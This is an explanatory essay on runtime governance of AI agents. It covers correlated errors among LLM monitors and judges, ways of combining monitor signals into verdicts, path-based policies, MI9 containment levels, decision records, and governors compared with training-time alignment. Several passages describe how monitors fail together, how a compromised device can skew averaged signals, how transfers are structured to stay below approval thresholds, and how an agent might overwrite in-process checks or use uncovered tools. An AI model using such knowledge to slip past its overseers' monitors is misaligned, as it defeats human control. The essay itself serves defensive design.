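Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's output. In theory, this is very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

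Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

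The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using separate universities didn't help, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both.

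Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students checked for only one of these.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This would produce shared errors even among people who have nothing else in common. Suppose four in five frauds are crude, and each monitor misses 5% of them, while the rest are subtle, and each monitor misses 80% of those. Each monitor still misses 20% overall. Even if the three err independently within each kind of fraud, they all miss

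0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 10%

of frauds, rather than 0.8%.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had involved in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the agents the same specification, using models from several companies and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests had 429 joint failures in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

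Voting still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority of three failed 131 times. With independent programs that had the same failure rates, a majority of three would have failed less than once per million. Knight and Leveson had similarly concluded that voting may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, though their result didn't show that it is useless.

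### Shared errors among language models

Monitors bought from different AI companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. In one set of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

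A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlation into an effective number of monitors. The average of *n* votes varies less than a single vote, but correlation weakens the effect. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, the *n* votes are as informative as

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With ρ at 0.39, no number of extra monitors would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

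Two studies applied the formula to language models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better.

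| Judges | Study | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 9 models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges: five small models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 leading models from three companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 11 judges: six leading and five small models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. People also disagree on some of these questions, so "wrong" is slightly too strong, but the effective number of independent judges was no higher on a second task with definite answers. Using judges from different suppliers gave little protection, and in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

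The most accurate models may have the most strongly correlated errors. The three leading models in the table were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. There is only weak evidence that this happens because good models get the easy questions right and fail together on the hard ones. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty for the smaller models, and the correlation barely changed. Kohli found that difficulty, as measured by disagreement among people, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

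Other tasks show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select that model's answer.

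These figures are for a judge of legal answers, so they may not carry over exactly to safety monitors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors of three types. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed harmful requests together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The best monitor missed 153 of 344 harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, while all seven together, held to the same total rate, missed 184. Adding monitors can make detection worse because they share one false alarm allowance, so each needs a stricter threshold. If they mostly catch the same requests, the extra monitors add few detections to make up for this.

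### Do four kinds of verdict overlap?

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, compared monitors that differ much more from one another. He used 456 recorded runs in which an agent helped simulated customers of a telecom company, and gave each run four verdicts:

- The outcome check tests whether the run reached the result that the benchmark requires.
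- The rule checker tests the full record against 19 rules taken from the company's policy.
- The support check flags a run if the agent announces a repair that its own diagnostics don't confirm, or sells extra data without having seen that the customer had run out.
- The trained monitor predicts failure from the run so far. Huang trained it on the outcome check's labels.

The trained monitor flagged 183 of the 456 runs, and the outcome check flagged 231. If their verdicts were independent, both would flag about 93 of the same runs (183 × 231 / 456).

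| Pair of verdicts | Runs flagged by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules and support | 102 | 87 |
| Rules and trained monitor | 131 | 136 |
| Rules and outcome | 178 | 171 |
| Support and trained monitor | 30 | 47 |
| Support and outcome | 46 | 59 |
| Trained monitor and outcome | 161 | 93 |

The trained monitor and the outcome check overlap heavily because the monitor learned from the outcome check's labels. Huang therefore doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation. The monitor also learned to miss violations that the outcome check misses. In 30 runs, the agent broke policy by restoring a phone line after seeing a record that the contract had ended. The rule checker caught all 30 violations, while the outcome check passed 22 of them and the trained monitor caught none.

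The rule checker's overlaps are all fairly close to chance, and it flagged 95 runs that no other method did. This is good evidence that it adds something, but it doesn't show the independence that Chair and Varshney's rule needs. Two good detectors of the same harm would overlap more than chance across all runs, because both would respond to that harm. An overlap of 178 against an expected 171 means that a broken rule barely helps predict whether the task failed. The two methods detect different problems, so a governor should treat a broken rule as a reason to act in itself and not as extra evidence of a failed task.

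Huang's figures describe this set of runs and may not generalise. The 456 runs aren't independent cases, because they consist of four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and his checkers were simple stand-ins for more developed methods. Nobody independently audited the runs, so the overlaps don't show how many flags were correct or whether the 49 unflagged runs were sound.

### Where shared errors come from

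The most obvious source of shared mistakes is a shared base model. Two monitors with different instructions may still run on the same model and inherit its weaknesses. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting among programs written by language models. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model had written every program in the group, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. This fits a follow-up to the anti-missile experiment, in which Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

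Monitors can also make the same mistakes because they share training data. Models from different companies can learn from much of the same text. If a company trains two classifiers on last year's fraud cases, both will have the same gaps, and if its staff mislabelled a kind of fraud as honest, both will learn that mistake.

Monitors can also make the same mistake because they share the same evidence, and even a perfect model can't fix that. If an honest supplier and an impostor could have written the same covering email, no monitor that reads only the email can reliably tell which of them sent it, regardless of who built the monitor.

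### What the remedies cost

Giving the monitors different records remedies the problem of shared evidence. In the accounts system, one monitor could read the email, another the supplier's bank details that the company recorded when it first signed the contract, and a third the purchase order. The governor can then count sources instead of votes. Three approvals from monitors that all read the email would count as one, and the payment would also need an approval based on a second record. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that requiring approvals from monitors that had read at least two independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

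Each extra source needs a connection, access rights and someone to keep its records correct. It also has to be independent of the other sources. If a clerk updates the supplier's bank details from the covering email, the email and the supplier record become one source, although the governor still counts two. Some actions have no second source. A company can compare a payment with an order, but it may have no record to check an apology against before an agent sends it to a customer.

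Using a different method helps when the monitors would otherwise work in similar ways. A rule checker doesn't share a language model's training, and it takes almost no compute to run. Most of the work is in writing the rules and keeping them up to date. Huang's rules came from policy documents, and people checked each one and had to repair two. A rule checker also misses anything its rules don't cover.

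Mixing language models is the easiest remedy to buy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just three leading models reached 93.3%. The small models were more independent but much less accurate, so the company would pay for eleven models on every action and get more mistakes than with three.

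Better ways of combining the votes recover little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error rates from the votes alone, but neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Allowing for the correlation can still help a governor, because its decision depends on how likely harm is as well as which answer is more likely. With the three copies, this catches no more fraud, but it lowers the estimated probability of fraud after three flags from 80% to 1.6%.

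The company can correct for shared errors by counting how often each combination of flags occurred among past payments known to be fraudulent or honest. Suppose all three monitors flagged 70 of 100 frauds and 200 of 10,000 honest payments. That combination is 0.70 / 0.02 = 35 times as likely for a fraud as for an honest payment. Treating the monitors as independent and multiplying their three separate ratios of 16 would have given 4,096. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with all three flags has about a 3.4% probability of being fraud. The company can calculate this without assuming independence or knowing why the monitors share errors.

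The drawback is how much data this requires. Three monitors have eight possible combinations of flags, but ten have 1,024, and most of those would never occur among 100 frauds. A single average correlation requires far less data, but it can mislead. Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which one group of judges failed together. As these cases became more common, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority vote was becoming less reliable. They recommend checking any combining rule on trusted examples, about 100 in their tests, and repeating the check whenever the judges or the task change.

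Even if at least one monitor caught each of 100 known frauds, all three could still miss as many as 3% of frauds. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below the 0.8% that independence predicts, the company would need about 370 frauds without a single joint miss. Showing a lower rate would take even more. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption of independence. A cap on the agent's total payments per day is therefore useful, because it limits the loss even when every monitor is wrong.

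## What is lost when many signals become one verdict?

The payment software can only release the €18,000 or hold it, so the pass, the 0.7 and the 0.4 must become one instruction. A single verdict also prevents contradictory instructions. If the content classifier and the behaviour detector could each instruct the software, one might cancel the payment while the other sent it back for another attempt. With a single verdict, a manager who wants to know why the supplier hasn't been paid has one record to read, and one team is accountable for the decision.

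The single verdict "hold" replaces everything the monitors published. A clerk who picks up the held payment can't tell from it whether the trouble lies in the email or the account, whether the evidence was strong or borderline, whether the monitors disagreed, or whether any earlier events mattered. Each of these could change what the clerk does next.

### Different problems in one number

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a governor, called a policy engine, that scores each proposed action against a set of policies. Each score is meant to be the probability that the action breaks that policy. The engine treats the scores as independent and combines them into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy.

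Suppose ten policies each return 0.1. The combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One policy returning 0.65 and nine returning 0 give the same result, but then a reviewer has one specific problem to investigate, while with ten low scores there may be nothing in particular to find. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They advise companies to run a new policy in log-only mode before letting it affect decisions. The 65% also isn't yet a real probability. In the commercial version from Kyvvu, a company affiliated with at least two of the three researchers, the scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has checked them against actual violation rates.

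An average can hide a problem completely. RiskGate, the system described in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, calculates a health index as a weighted average of three safety margins, for drift in the agent's behaviour (weight 0.5), unequal treatment of customer groups (0.3) and the stability of the system's own threshold-setting (0.2). A margin is 1 when the measured value is zero, and negative when the value has passed its limit.

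In a worked example with invented figures, a loan system eventually blocks 38% of applications from a minority group and 12% of everyone else's. The gap of 26 percentage points breaks the limit of 25, but the index is still 0.63 because the other two margins are healthy. The index also gives poor warning of the breach. After 300 applications, extending its trend puts zero another 1,219 applications away, while the fairness limit is only 181 away. RiskGate therefore classifies the system's overall state by its worst margin and reports which margin that is.

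The index also loses information about severity, because it cuts off each margin at −1. Drift at twice its limit and drift at eleven times its limit lower the index by the same amount. RiskGate doesn't use the uncut figure in any decision, but it keeps the figure in its logs, so an investigator can rank incidents by severity afterwards.

### Accurate signals and a wrong conclusion

Ko and Jin (2026) use design fiction in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* to explore the loss of context and disagreement. In their story, fourteen-year-old Peter has grown quiet. Five connected objects observe him: a desk and a cafeteria tray at school, a lamp and a bed at home, and his phone. The tray registers uneaten lunches, the desk less participation in class, the phone far fewer messages, and the bed late nights. The objects vote four to one to act, and his parents receive the message "Peter might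 be going through a difficult time."

In one version, Peter is depressed because of bullying, and the message helps. In another, he has taken up a competitive game with his friends. He skips lunch to practise and eats energy bars, reads strategy guides under his desk, talks to his friends by voice instead of text, and plays until late. Every observation was accurate, but the conclusion that he was depressed was wrong. Peter feels betrayed and starts leaving his phone in his locker.

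Better sensors wouldn't have prevented this, because one new hobby produced all the signals and the objects treated their agreement as confirmation. Similarly, one honest but unusual email can make all the monitors raise a flag. The message also left out the evidence. If his parents had read "he returns his lunch uneaten", they could have asked him about lunch. A clerk who reads "the account is new and the email is urgent" can call the supplier, but can't work out what to check from a 9% probability of fraud.

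In a third version, the objects reach a deadlock and days pass without any action. The phone concludes with 90% confidence that Peter is only socialising differently, and the bed concludes with 90% confidence that something is wrong. The desk agrees with the bed, the tray agrees with the phone, and the lamp abstains. Neither the phone nor the bed can examine the other's evidence, because platform terms prevent the phone from sharing his chats and health data rules prevent the bed from sharing its measurements.

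If one monitor estimates a 90% chance that something is wrong and another estimates 10%, a governor that averages them gets 50%. It would get the same figure from two monitors that each report 50% because they have no evidence. But the two cases call for different responses. Confident monitors that disagree probably have different evidence, and someone who can see all of it may be able to settle the matter, while monitors with no evidence need new information.

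A deadline and a tie-breaking rule would end the deadlock without resolving the disagreement. For the €18,000 payment, the rule can be to hold the money while a clerk makes a phone call, but for Peter, waiting may be the harmful choice. Ko and Jin leave open how to resolve such conflicts but suggest options such as giving more weight to the object with relevant expertise or requiring more agreement when the stakes are higher. Whichever rule a company chooses, a sharp conflict is a good reason to ask a human, who should receive both views rather than their average.

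Averaging also helps an attacker. In the last version, Peter buys a smart speaker whose software serves someone who wants to keep help from reaching him. The speaker consistently reports 20% concern. Averaged with the tray's 85%, this gives 52.5%, which is below the threshold for acting. If the governor kept the separate reports, someone could notice that the speaker's reports contradict those of the other objects every time.

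### The path behind an action

The reason for a verdict may also lie many steps before the action. An agent may have good reason to read a customer database, and good reason to email someone outside the company, but doing one after the other may leak data. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the whole path:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path of completed steps with their inputs and outputs, and *s*\* is the proposed action. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which kinds of data each has read. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

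Their policy against data leaks gives each data source a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the score is the highest level it has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. If that level is 4 on a scale of 5, an outgoing email scores 0.8, even if it looks harmless. This is cautious, since the email may contain none of the level 4 data.

Another policy concerns the barrier a bank must keep between its advisers, who learn about pending deals, and its traders. Once an agent has read deal data, the policy returns 1 for any action that involves the trading side. It needs Σ because an advisory agent can breach the barrier by delegating a task to a trading agent, even when neither agent's own path contains a violation.

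Rereading a path of thousands of steps before each action would be slow, so the engine keeps a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps, and whether a human approval has occurred. These values are enough for the policies in the paper, but they can leave out details that a better policy would need. One of the policies lets a high-risk agent act outside the company if a human approval appears anywhere in its path. If the accounts agent obtained approval for a €200 bill, that approval would also satisfy the policy for the €18,000 payment later in the task. To prevent this, the engine has to store which action the person approved. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments, so how often such gaps would matter is unknown.

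RiskGate keeps history in the stages that only update its estimates. These stages learn what is normal for the agent, measure its current drift and choose the drift threshold. They can't block actions, but they supply the numbers for the drift test, one of the stages that can. Once a stage has blocked an action, no later stage can reverse the block. This arrangement lets evidence that is too weak to stop one action count towards later decisions, and lets a company add measurements without giving each one the power to stop payments.

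A separate component checks whole sequences. In the paper's example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to one account within half an hour, because transfers of $5,000 or more need two approvals. Each transfer passes the ordinary stages, as the drift measure stays below 0.002 bits, against a limit of 0.085, and the health index stays at about 0.91. The sequence check blocks the fifth transfer because it would bring the total to $24,000.

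By that point, $19,200 has already gone. The paper's definition of the pattern requires only three transfers, so a check before each one could probably have stopped the third and kept the loss to $9,600. The example is calculated from assumed figures, and the paper reports no measured detection or false alarm rates.

### MI9: four levels of containment

A verdict can convey more when the governor has more options than allow and block. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a governor. The team works in the Barclays department that manages model risk, and Wang is also at Columbia University.

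MI9's monitors subscribe to standard events, as in AgenticRV. These events include changes of goal and uses of memory as well as tool calls. One monitor checks the agent's permissions, another checks the order of events, and a third looks for drift. An escalation controller, which is the governor, combines their signals and chooses one of four levels of containment:

1. Under closer monitoring, the agent keeps working while the system collects more data and people review its high-risk decisions.
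2. Under planning intervention, the agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. Under tool restriction, the agent loses some of its tools or gets safer versions of them, such as read-only access.
4. Under isolation, the agent runs in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated responses.

At the third level, the accounts agent could still read invoices but not pay them. Wang and colleagues treat complete shutdown as a last resort because an abrupt stop can do damage. For example, a trading agent might be stopped after buying shares but before making the second trade that protects the bank if their price falls.

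The controller weights signals by the agent's risk tier, so the same violation leads to stricter containment for an agent in a higher tier. A company finds the tier by scoring the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve features, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers between sessions). The agent's risk index is the total divided by 36, and the tiers change at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

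This index loses information just as a combined verdict does. Wang and colleagues weight the three groups equally because a highly autonomous agent that never adapts poses different risks from a highly adaptive one that remembers nothing. But if each scores 12 points in its strong group and none elsewhere, both get 0.33 and fall in the same tier. The index also leaves out how much damage the agent could do. An accounts agent that follows fixed steps may score lower than a research assistant with a long memory, even though only the accounts agent can send €25,000 to a criminal. The paper's appendix suggests that companies also score the context, including the money at risk and how easily someone could undo the action. Each company has to build the scoring model for its own controller.

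A sample table for an investment bank assigns a different level of containment to each kind of concern. A trading agent gets closer monitoring if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses tools if it uses an unauthorised financial instrument, and goes into isolation if its position exceeds 150% of its limit. Anyone who knows the table can infer from the level of containment roughly what went wrong.

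MI9 treats drift as a risk factor rather than a violation. The drift monitor compares the agent's recent behaviour, such as which tools it uses and in what order, with its past behaviour under the same goal. An agent is supposed to adapt, so a change may be an improvement. If the accounts agent makes twice as many payments in December, the cause may be an intruder or the end of the year. Persistent drift may lead to closer monitoring, a review of the agent's permissions or a check by a human.

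RiskGate, by contrast, blocks the current action when drift passes its limit. That may suit an agent whose mistakes are very damaging, but the drift score describes the last 200 or 300 events, so RiskGate can block a legitimate payment because of earlier activity. MI9's approach seems better for most office work, if someone responds to the warnings.

### How well did MI9 do?

Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two tools for recording software activity, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each combined with the rule engine Open Policy Agent. They used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack.

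| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with rules | LangSmith with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Attempted violations stopped | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Detections traced from the agent's reasoning to the outcome | 82.2% | 44.8% | 34.8% |

MI9 detected almost every violation but stopped fewer than three in five. For an agent that moves money, the share of violations stopped matters more than the share detected.

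All of these figures are weak evidence because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and evaluated the results. The test may measure how well Gemini can describe a successful governor more than how well MI9's rules work. The team did hide the correct labels from the judging model and released its prompts and scripts so that others can repeat the test.

The comparison also favoured MI9. The two baselines didn't receive events about the agent's goals and memory, which made it harder for them to trace a violation back to the agent's reasoning. The scenarios also fit MI9's stated purpose poorly. Only nine were labelled as privilege escalation, one of the four risks MI9 was designed for, and 111 involved data poisoning, even though the paper excludes harms from training data.

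MI9's reported false positive rate is the share of its claimed detections that were false alarms. To estimate how often MI9 would disrupt legitimate work, a company needs to know what share of harmless activity it flags, which the reported rate doesn't measure.

### One decision or several?

Each level of containment must be enforced in the agent's permissions, its tools or the machine it runs on. Many companies already have separate controls in these places, each with its own rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* puts four such controls under a central decision-maker, called the reasoning plane. The network plane controls which services the agent can reach, and the identity plane controls its credentials. The endpoint plane checks the machine, and the data plane limits which records the agent can read.

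The best argument for a central decision is that separate checks can each be right and still together approve something that nobody authorised. Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to make payments asks a planning agent to settle a bill, and the planning agent passes the job to the accounts agent. The identity system confirms that the accounts agent may make payments. The network allows a connection to the bank, the machine is secure, and the invoice isn't confidential. All four checks pass, although the trainee had no right to order the payment.

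The reasoning plane checks the whole chain and allows only what every member may do. The trainee lacks permission to pay, so the plane stops the payment. Besides allowing or denying an action, the plane can pause it, escalate it to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition is met, or roll it back. "Defer until the supplier confirms the account by phone" gives the clerk much of the explanation that a plain "hold" leaves out.

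One argument for local decisions is speed. A network control can act in under a millisecond and an identity check takes tens of milliseconds, but detailed checks on data can take seconds. An action that has to wait for all four planes takes as long as the slowest one. The Five-Plane architecture allows low-stakes actions to go ahead before the slow planes have finished, and rolls the actions back if one of those planes fails. That works for a calendar entry, but a bank transfer may be impossible to recover. Letting actions go ahead early also conflicts with the paper's statement that no action may proceed when only some planes have carried out their instructions.

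Local decisions also protect the system when the central component fails. If the bank sets its own transfer limit, that limit still works when the company's governor has been compromised. The specialists who run each control understand it better than a central team would, and they can update it without waiting for that team.

Companies can get much of the benefit of both central and local control. Under the Five-Plane architecture, an action already fails if an instruction conflicts with a plane's own constraints. A company could therefore require central approval for every action and let each local control keep a few fixed limits. The local controls could stop an action but never approve one alone, which would have prevented the trainee's payment and would still limit the damage from a compromised governor. The drawback is that more controls could block a legitimate payment, so the record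 must identify which one stopped it.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the central decision, since a test version of the decision-making core took less than ten microseconds per decision. The paper leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work, so it does not measure how well the planes work together.

### What a decision record must keep

A verdict can be brief if the system keeps a detailed record of how it was reached. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing the agent's identity, its path, the shared state, the proposed action, the combined score, the engine's response and the version of the policies in force at every step. Their policies always return the same score for the same input, so an auditor can rerun them and recover the individual scores behind the combined score.

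Rerunning a monitor based on a language model doesn't reliably reproduce its score. It might give the supplier's email 0.7 today and 0.5 tomorrow, so the record has to contain the original output. Kaptein and colleagues record it by treating each call to such a monitor as another step in the path.

For the €18,000 payment, a useful record would look something like this:

| What to keep | Entry for the held payment | What a reviewer can find out |
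|---|---|---|
| Exact action | €18,000, new account number, invoice number | What the agent proposed |
| Chain of authority | The employee who assigned the task, then the accounts agent | Whether everyone in the chain had the right to order it |
| Original signals and monitor versions | Pass, 0.7 and 0.4, with the time of each | What kind of concern arose, and whether the monitors agreed |
| Each monitor's input | Amount and supplier name; email; earlier payments | Which facts a monitor could not have considered |
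| Missing or late signals | None | Whether the evidence was complete |
| Relevant history | Three years of payments to the old account | Why this payment was unusual |
| Combining rule and policy version | Weights, threshold and date of the last change | Whether the governor applied the right rule |
| Verdict and software's response | Ask a human; payment held | Whether the software obeyed |
| Human decision | Who called the supplier, on which number, and the answer | Why the payment finally went out or didn't |

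Companies could easily overlook the entry for each monitor's input. In Peter's case, those entries would have shown that the tray weighed only the food served at school and that the phone had no access to his voice chats. A reader could then have asked whether he was eating and talking elsewhere.

When several agents share a task, the record also has to show which of them did what. *SARC* (2026), a framework related to path policies, keeps a tree of the agents' actions. It also assigns each constraint to a class, which preserves the kind of concern, and its queue for human review accounts for how long an action remains reversible. A payment record should include that deadline, because once the money has left, an objection can only start an attempt to recover it.

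The information that explains a verdict may not be enough to contest it. A weighted total of 0.54 may explain why the governor held a payment, but an honest supplier can't dispute that number. The supplier can dispute "this account doesn't match our records" by having its bank confirm the change. The company can then correct that entry and run the decision again. The company also needs someone with authority to overrule the result, since a complete record doesn't settle who is responsible for a wrong decision. Ko and Jin raise the same question of responsibility about Peter's desk, the software that combined the signals, and the manufacturer.

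A detailed record creates a privacy problem because it contains the sensitive data that the system is supposed to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting it in two. Auditors could have broad access to facts such as the policy version and the verdict, while only people investigating an incident could read the emails and other content. The people who handle objections would need access to the content too, because a supplier's complaint may depend on what the email contained.

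The company also can't show the whole record to everyone who objects. The person complaining about the held €18,000 may be the impostor, and the classifier's score would help him write a more convincing email. It would be safer to tell him only that the company could not confirm the new account, and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

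## How does runtime governance differ from training a model to behave well?

When the accounts agent proposes the €18,000 payment to an impostor, a governor tries to stop the payment. A developer can also use training-time alignment, which changes the model itself so that it proposes phoning the supplier instead.

### How training changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is

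1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))).

If one answer scores two points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces many of the human comparisons with written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revised versions. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace people's. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its latest set of principles directly in training, to create example data and rank responses. The document relies more on general principles than on rigid rules, but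 keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons.

To train the accounts agent, a developer could collect emails about changed bank details and give high scores to answers that propose calling the supplier. The model would then propose such calls more often. But the weights contain no explicit rule such as "never pay an unconfirmed account", and nobody can tell from them which emails would still fool the model.

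### Five points of comparison

| | Training | Governor |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The model's weights | Which of the agent's actions take effect |
| When it acts | Before release, with effects on everything the model later writes | Between a tool call and its execution |
| Who controls it | Usually the model's provider | Usually the company that runs the agent |
| How to update it | Train, test and release a new version | Change a rule, a threshold or a monitor |
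| What an auditor can check | How the model behaves on test cases | The signals, rule and verdict for each action |

The company in the example rents its model, so it may be unable to change the weights, and the provider doesn't know about its €25,000 limit. A governor lets the company set that limit itself. But when a provider improves a model, every customer benefits, including those who would never build a governor.

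A company can add an account to a blocked list in minutes, but a provider that retrains a model to fix one weakness has to test much more than that weakness, because the same weights produce all the model's behaviour. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) objects to RLHF because it mixes the rules with the rest of the model's behaviour, which makes the rules harder to inspect or correct separately.

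After a bad payment, an auditor can rerun the governor's fixed rules on the recorded inputs. The model can generate an explanation of its choice, but that explanation is more text from the same model. The auditor could also test the model on a thousand emails like the one that led to the payment and count how often it makes the same mistake. This would estimate the failure rate but wouldn't establish why the model failed on the original email.

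### Three layers of control

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) divides controls into three layers. The training layer affects what a model is likely to produce, and the provider is responsible for it. The inference layer limits what the model may output, using written instructions, output filters and similar checks, and is usually the responsibility of whoever builds the application. The execution layer controls which actions may take effect, and is the responsibility of the operator, here the company running the accounts agent.

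Dobrin and Chmiel object to the first two layers mainly because the agent can get around them. If a check runs in the same process as an agent that can execute code, the agent may be able to overwrite the check or call a tool that the check doesn't cover. Their system, the kernel, therefore runs as a separate process on the only route to the tools. If the kernel is unreachable, actions fail and the agent won't start. The kernel also records each permission in a signed log that outsiders can verify with the operator's key.

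The division sorts controls by where they run, which is more useful for finding ways around them than for assessing how accurate they are. The content classifier in the accounts system reads text, like a filter in the inference layer, but its score contributes to a decision in the execution layer. Moving the classifier to a separate machine would make it harder to tamper with, but it would still give the supplier's email a score of 0.7.

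### Authorised does not mean harmless

According to Dobrin and Chmiel, the first two layers are limited by what engineers can measure, while the third is limited by what they can prove. They do have a proof. Using an automated theorem prover on a model of the system, they show that in the fail-closed configuration

the gate lets an action through ⇒ the kernel answered "allow" and there was no communication error.

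They also checked part of the real code. When the kernel stops responding, a component called a circuit breaker refuses requests for a while, then lets one through to test whether the kernel has recovered. Its decision depends on which of three states it is in, whether the waiting time is over, and whether a test request is already under way. The proof covers all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they have only tested the code that evaluates policies, signs permits and maintains the log.

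Neither proof shows that "allow" was the right answer. Suppose the impostor also deceives a manager, who approves the €18,000 payment, and company policy permits payments with a manager's approval. The kernel returns "allow", the signature is valid, and the log proves that the company authorised the payment, even though the money goes to a criminal. To rule this out, the company would need a second theorem, "allow ⇒ harmless". But whether the payment is harmless depends on who owns the account, which the kernel cannot prove.

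*Right-to-Act* (2026) separates whether policy permits an action from whether the decision meets the conditions for carrying it out legitimately. Checking those conditions could catch some bad decisions that a policy check would miss, such as a permitted payment to an unconfirmed bank account, if confirmation were one of the conditions. But someone has to choose the conditions, and how useful it is to prove that an action meets them depends on how well they were chosen.

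Proof is most useful for limiting damage. If every route to the bank passes through a correct check that refuses payments over €25,000, no email can cause the agent to send €26,000 in one payment. This holds even if the model is badly trained and the classifier is wrong. The €18,000 invoice is under the limit, so the company still has to rely on measured error rates for it.

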